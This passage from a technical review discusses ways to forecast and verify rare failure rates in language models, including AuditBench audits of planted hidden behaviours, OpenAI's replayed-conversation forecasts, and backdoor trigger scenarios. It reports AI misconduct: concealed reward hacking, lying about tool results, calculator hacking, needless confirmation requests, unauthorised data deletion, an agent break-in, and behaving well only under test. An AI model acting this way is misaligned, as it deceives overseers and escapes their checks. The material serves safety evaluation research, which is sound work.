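A ranking of training examples is enough for a developer who only wants to know which ones to remove. Forecasting a failure rate requires scores that keep their scale and, as with susceptibilities, a tested way to convert predicted changes into rates. Because the examples that matter differ between models, a conversion fitted on one model may not hold for another.

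## Checking the predictions and comparing the methods

A forecast that a model will fail once in 100 million uses is hard to prove wrong. A tester who runs the model a million times will probably see no failures, whether the forecast is right, ten times too high or ten times too low. Researchers therefore test their methods in cases where they can learn the true answer. They sample small models until rare failures appear, plant a behaviour in a model and see whether a method finds it, or compare a forecast with what happens after release.

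### Brute-force sampling

If a failure has a probability of one in 100 million, a billion runs produce only about ten failures, which leaves an error of about 30% in the measured rate. Wu and Hilton could do billions of runs because their largest model had four layers and each run produced one token.

Checking many forecasts together takes fewer runs than checking each one separately. Suppose a method forecasts a rate of one in a million for each of 1,000 behaviours. Testing each behaviour 10,000 times takes 10 million runs, which should produce about ten failures. If 200 appear, the forecasts are too low on average. Ten failures would support the average but not the individual forecasts, since a single behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000 could account for all of them.

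A common compromise is to check a method on failures frequent enough to count, then assume it works as well on rarer ones. That assumption is risky. For example, QLD's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens.

### Planted behaviours

Researchers know the right answer for a planted behaviour because they trained it into the model. In a 2025 audit by Anthropic, four teams of people examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the scorer intended), and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

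For their own benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, like flattery, appear in many answers, while others, like giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, appear only in certain situations. They planted each behaviour by fine-tuning the model on either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a mild method or a stronger one that also penalises confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training, for a total of 56.

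The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs per tool on each model.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
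| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The model continues replies whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads the results of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

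In the assisted versions, a second model writes a varied set of inputs. Without this help, the agent often ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

Tools that read or alter activations were less useful. On models trained on documents with the mild anti-confession method, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

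Detection depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations using the stronger anti-confession method, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

These rates show how much a developer can learn from an audit that finds nothing. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit would have found it 58% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because some behaviours are consistently easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the agent identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but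 identified opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one of the models with that behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. AuditBench can't test this because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent gets ten guesses per run, so it could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. But they also trained their models to resist confessing, so a natural tendency that nobody has trained a model to hide could be easier to find by asking. The researchers say they don't know which kind of planting best represents future models,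 and recommend testing tools on several kinds.

The planted behaviours are also not very rare. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each one appeared more often in the trained model than in the original Llama across 50 scenarios designed to elicit it. The task is hard because the agent doesn't know what to look for. AuditBench therefore tests whether a method can identify an unknown behaviour, not whether it can estimate a probability of one in a million.

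Researchers could also test probability estimates by planting a behaviour. Suppose they train a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and define the input distribution so that the phrase appears in one prompt in a billion. They would then know, without brute-force sampling, that the true failure rate is one in a billion. They would have to make sure that the behaviour doesn't also occur without the phrase, as it did once in 5,000 answers in Goodfire's backdoor model.

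### Replaying real conversations

The most relevant check for a developer is what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI makes forecasts that it can later check:

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
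2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind, with fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate and help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and use through the programming interface, so the results may not apply to them.

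The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the new forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

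| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across 60 combinations of category and model, 40 of them analysed in retrospect, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some categories are always far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, for example, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

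The study doesn't show that simulation is more accurate overall than reusing the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation scored better in 8. Developers most need a forecast for categories like these, but they don't know beforehand which ones they will be.

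For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the categories that this test covers, the simulation got 12 of 13 directions right and the test got 7. Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any model and therefore predicted no change.

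### Why calculator hacking was missed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. This was forecast to become much rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own traffic. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the failure rate when model $X$ answers messages from model $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ the rate in real use. Then

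$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right shows the effect of using old conversations, and the second shows the effect of differences between the simulation and the real product. Those differences caused most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation but can't know what future users will ask.

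Coding agents are harder to simulate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that the software around an agent turns its output into real actions. A developer can't let an untested model take those actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had little information, a judge mistook its imitations for real ones only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the model could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access.

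Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The share for simulated conversations was close to 5.4%. The method is therefore more suitable for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, although such a model might still notice some detail of real use that the simulation fails to reproduce.

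Outside researchers can try the method without OpenAI's data by using messages from the public WildChat collection. Forecasts based on these messages were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

### How rare a failure the replay can find

Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of about 3 per 100,000 conversations for kinds of failure that nobody has named. They assumed that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A kind of failure at the threshold appears 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten such kinds, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The only new kind they know of from the study period is calculator hacking, which emerged with GPT-5.1. Their audit would have found it, but one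 fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit finds everything above the threshold.

The threshold doesn't apply to the 20 known categories, where a few flagged replies give a rough rate. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling, a method called importance sampling.

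### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. For GPT-5.5, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI explains that it later changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with the real rates. A series of forecasts is much less useful as evidence if the method changes before anyone can score them.

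OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next release, would produce 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% to 0.07%. The simulation contained no calculator hacking, but that result is hard to interpret because the earlier simulation had missed most of this behaviour in GPT-5.4. To check realism, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but this doesn't include the error from forecasting a new model with an old model's conversations.

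OpenAI also replayed coding sessions by its own employees. The simulation suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method, but some of the replayed sessions came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on an older model's traffic.

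OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new flagship received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol had received. If a particular behaviour never appeared in those tasks, its rate could still be as high as one in 18,000 by the $3/n$ bound. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

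Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, is more sceptical. In a comment quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, he did not find it encouraging that specific misaligned behaviours had fallen from a high rate in GPT-5.6 to about zero in Astra. Training on similar situations may have removed the behaviours from the tests without removing the tendency in other situations.

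### Two models with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical models each give a harmful answer once in 100 million conversations. The *phrase model* gives it whenever a certain phrase appears, which happens in one conversation in 100 million, and otherwise behaves just like a harmless model. The *uniform model* has the same one in 100 million chance of giving it on each prompt. For simplicity, each conversation contains one prompt and the harmful answer is always the same text.

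For each model, a replay of a million conversations has a 1% chance of containing a failure. Both replays will most likely find none, which gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, 300 times the true rate. If a failure appears after release, the developer can tell which model it is by repeating the conversation, because the phrase model will fail every time and the uniform model almost certainly won't fail again.

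Extrapolating from measured probabilities works for the uniform model. The tester computes the probability of the harmful text for a few prompts and gets one in 100 million each time. Since the probability doesn't vary, the tester correctly forecasts that the worst prompt will be no worse than the rest. The method usually misses the danger in the phrase model, because a test of 1,000 prompts has only a one in 100,000 chance of including the phrase. The forecast then describes ordinary prompts and misses one on which the model always produces the harmful text.

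A search over prompts would probably find no failure in either model. In the uniform model, every prompt is equally likely to produce the failure, and 10,000 attempts together have a one in 10,000 chance of producing it. Transluce's propensity bound could still reveal this low probability. In the phrase model, one prompt always produces the failure, but there is no sign of when the search is getting closer to it. If the phrase has four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{16}$ possible phrases.

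AuditBench gives a more hopeful example. The behaviour that favours Anthropic's researchers also depends on something in the prompt, and the agent rarely found it by chatting. With assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the users' messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue. A model trained on many examples containing a trigger phrase might similarly include the phrase in the users' messages it writes.

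Importance sampling over prompts would estimate the phrase model's rate correctly if its search distribution included the phrase often enough, and would otherwise estimate zero. It offers no advantage over direct sampling for the uniform model. Subset simulation stalls on both models if the severity score depends only on whether an answer is harmful.

Activation extrapolation estimates how often a target token has the highest logit. Suppose the first token of the harmful answer determines whether the rest follows. In the uniform model, this token never has the highest logit, so an accurate estimate would be zero, even though sampling can still produce the token. The phrase model and the model with a backdoor triggered by a secret signature both get the same estimate as a harmless model.

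For the uniform model, sampling from a worse variant is the second-best method, after reading the probability directly, and it also works when the harmful answer can take many forms. With a good variant, 100 answers could be enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Extrapolating between the two models should also come close if the probability follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For the phrase model, both methods correctly give a probability near zero for any prompt without the phrase, but a tester would be wrong to take that as the overall failure rate. Amplifying the difference from an earlier version of the phrase model helps only if the behaviour has leaked into ordinary prompts.

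Fine-tuning copies of two models on harmful data could make both misbehave, but the same training might also make a harmless model misbehave. The tester would need to compare how much harmful data it took to make each model misbehave with the amounts needed for known harmless models. Even then, the tester would learn which model changes more easily, not how often either model currently fails.

A susceptibility predicts how an observable would respond to new data. The observable could be the log-probability of the harmful answer on ordinary prompts. If the predicted response is a rise of 4.6, the uniform model's failure rate should increase about a hundredfold, from one in 100 million to one in a million. The phrase model may respond just like a harmless model because the prompts don't contain the phrase, so the susceptibility wouldn't reveal its present failures.

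Influence functions might reveal the trigger phrase if the tester has the training data. The tester would write the harmful answer and search for training examples that make it more likely. If the top-ranked examples all contain an odd phrase, the tester can try it on the model. This could fail if the model learned the triggered behaviour separately from its ordinary answers, or if the search leaves out the relevant data. For the uniform model, the ranking might show only many small contributions. The ranking would not give the failure rate for either model.

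### A direct comparison with search

AuditBench didn't include susceptibilities or influence functions among its tools. Experiments on those measures mostly compared their predictions with the results of retraining, with known circuits or with other ways of ranking data. These comparisons don't show whether either measure would find planted behaviours that a search over prompts misses, or find the same behaviours with less computing power.

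AuditBench's models would be good for testing this, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the training data along with the models. In one test, researchers would start from the original Llama, write observables for all 14 behaviours, estimate how strongly each responds to a planting dataset, and check whether the strongest response identifies the behaviour that appears after fine-tuning. They would then check whether a search on the fine-tuned model, with the same computing budget, identifies the same behaviour. Some of the models should have no planted behaviour, so that the test also measures false alarms.

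In the table below, a false alarm is an estimate that is too high or a report of a behaviour the model doesn't have. A miss is an estimate that is too low or a failure to report a behaviour the model does have. The fifth column gives the rarest events for which researchers have checked the method's estimates against measured rates.

| Method | Access needed | Specified in advance | Result | Rarest event checked | Main cause of false alarms | Main cause of misses |
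|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Past conversations and the new model | Grading rules for known behaviours | Failure rate | About 1 in 100,000 | Grading errors | Too few conversations, or an unrealistic simulation |
| Extrapolation to more prompts | Token probabilities or many sampled answers | Harmful text and input distribution | Risk at deployment scale | The worst of 90,000 prompts | Noise and bias in the fitted line | Kinds of prompt absent from the test |
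| Search over prompts | Ability to send prompts | Behaviour or judging rules | Failing prompts | No rate to check | Judge errors | No sign that the search is getting closer |
| Importance sampling over prompts | Prompt probabilities, often gradients | Behaviour and input distribution | Failure rate | About 1 in a billion, in tiny models | Judge errors, or walks stuck among failing prompts | Failures the search never reaches |
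| Subset simulation | Ability to send prompts | Severity score and prompt generator | Failure rate | Only fairly common events | Unrealistic prompts | Severity that doesn't rise gradually |
| Activation extrapolation | Activations and final layer | One target token and input distribution | Probability of that token | About 1 in a billion, in tiny models | Wrongly assumed independence | Triggers absent from the sample |
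| Reweighting a worse variant | Token probabilities and a variant | Prompt and judging rules | Failure rate for one prompt | About 1 in a billion for specific tokens, 1 in 1,000 for harmful answers | Judge errors on common answers | Variant fails in different words |
| Extrapolation between two models | Logits of both models | Prompt and judging rules | Failure rate for one prompt | A few in 100,000 | Path that isn't a straight line | Variant fails in different words |
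| Fine-tuning on altered data | Ability to fine-tune | Dataset and test questions | Failure rate of the altered copy | None for the original model | Training that teaches the behaviour | Questions that don't elicit it |
| Susceptibilities | Weights and training data | Observable and data change | Predicted direction and rate of change | No failure rate checked | Sampling noise, or too large a data change | Observable that leaves out the behaviour |
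| Influence functions | Weights and training examples | Observable | Ranking of training examples | No failure rate checked | Shared topic or wording | Many weak contributions, or missing data |
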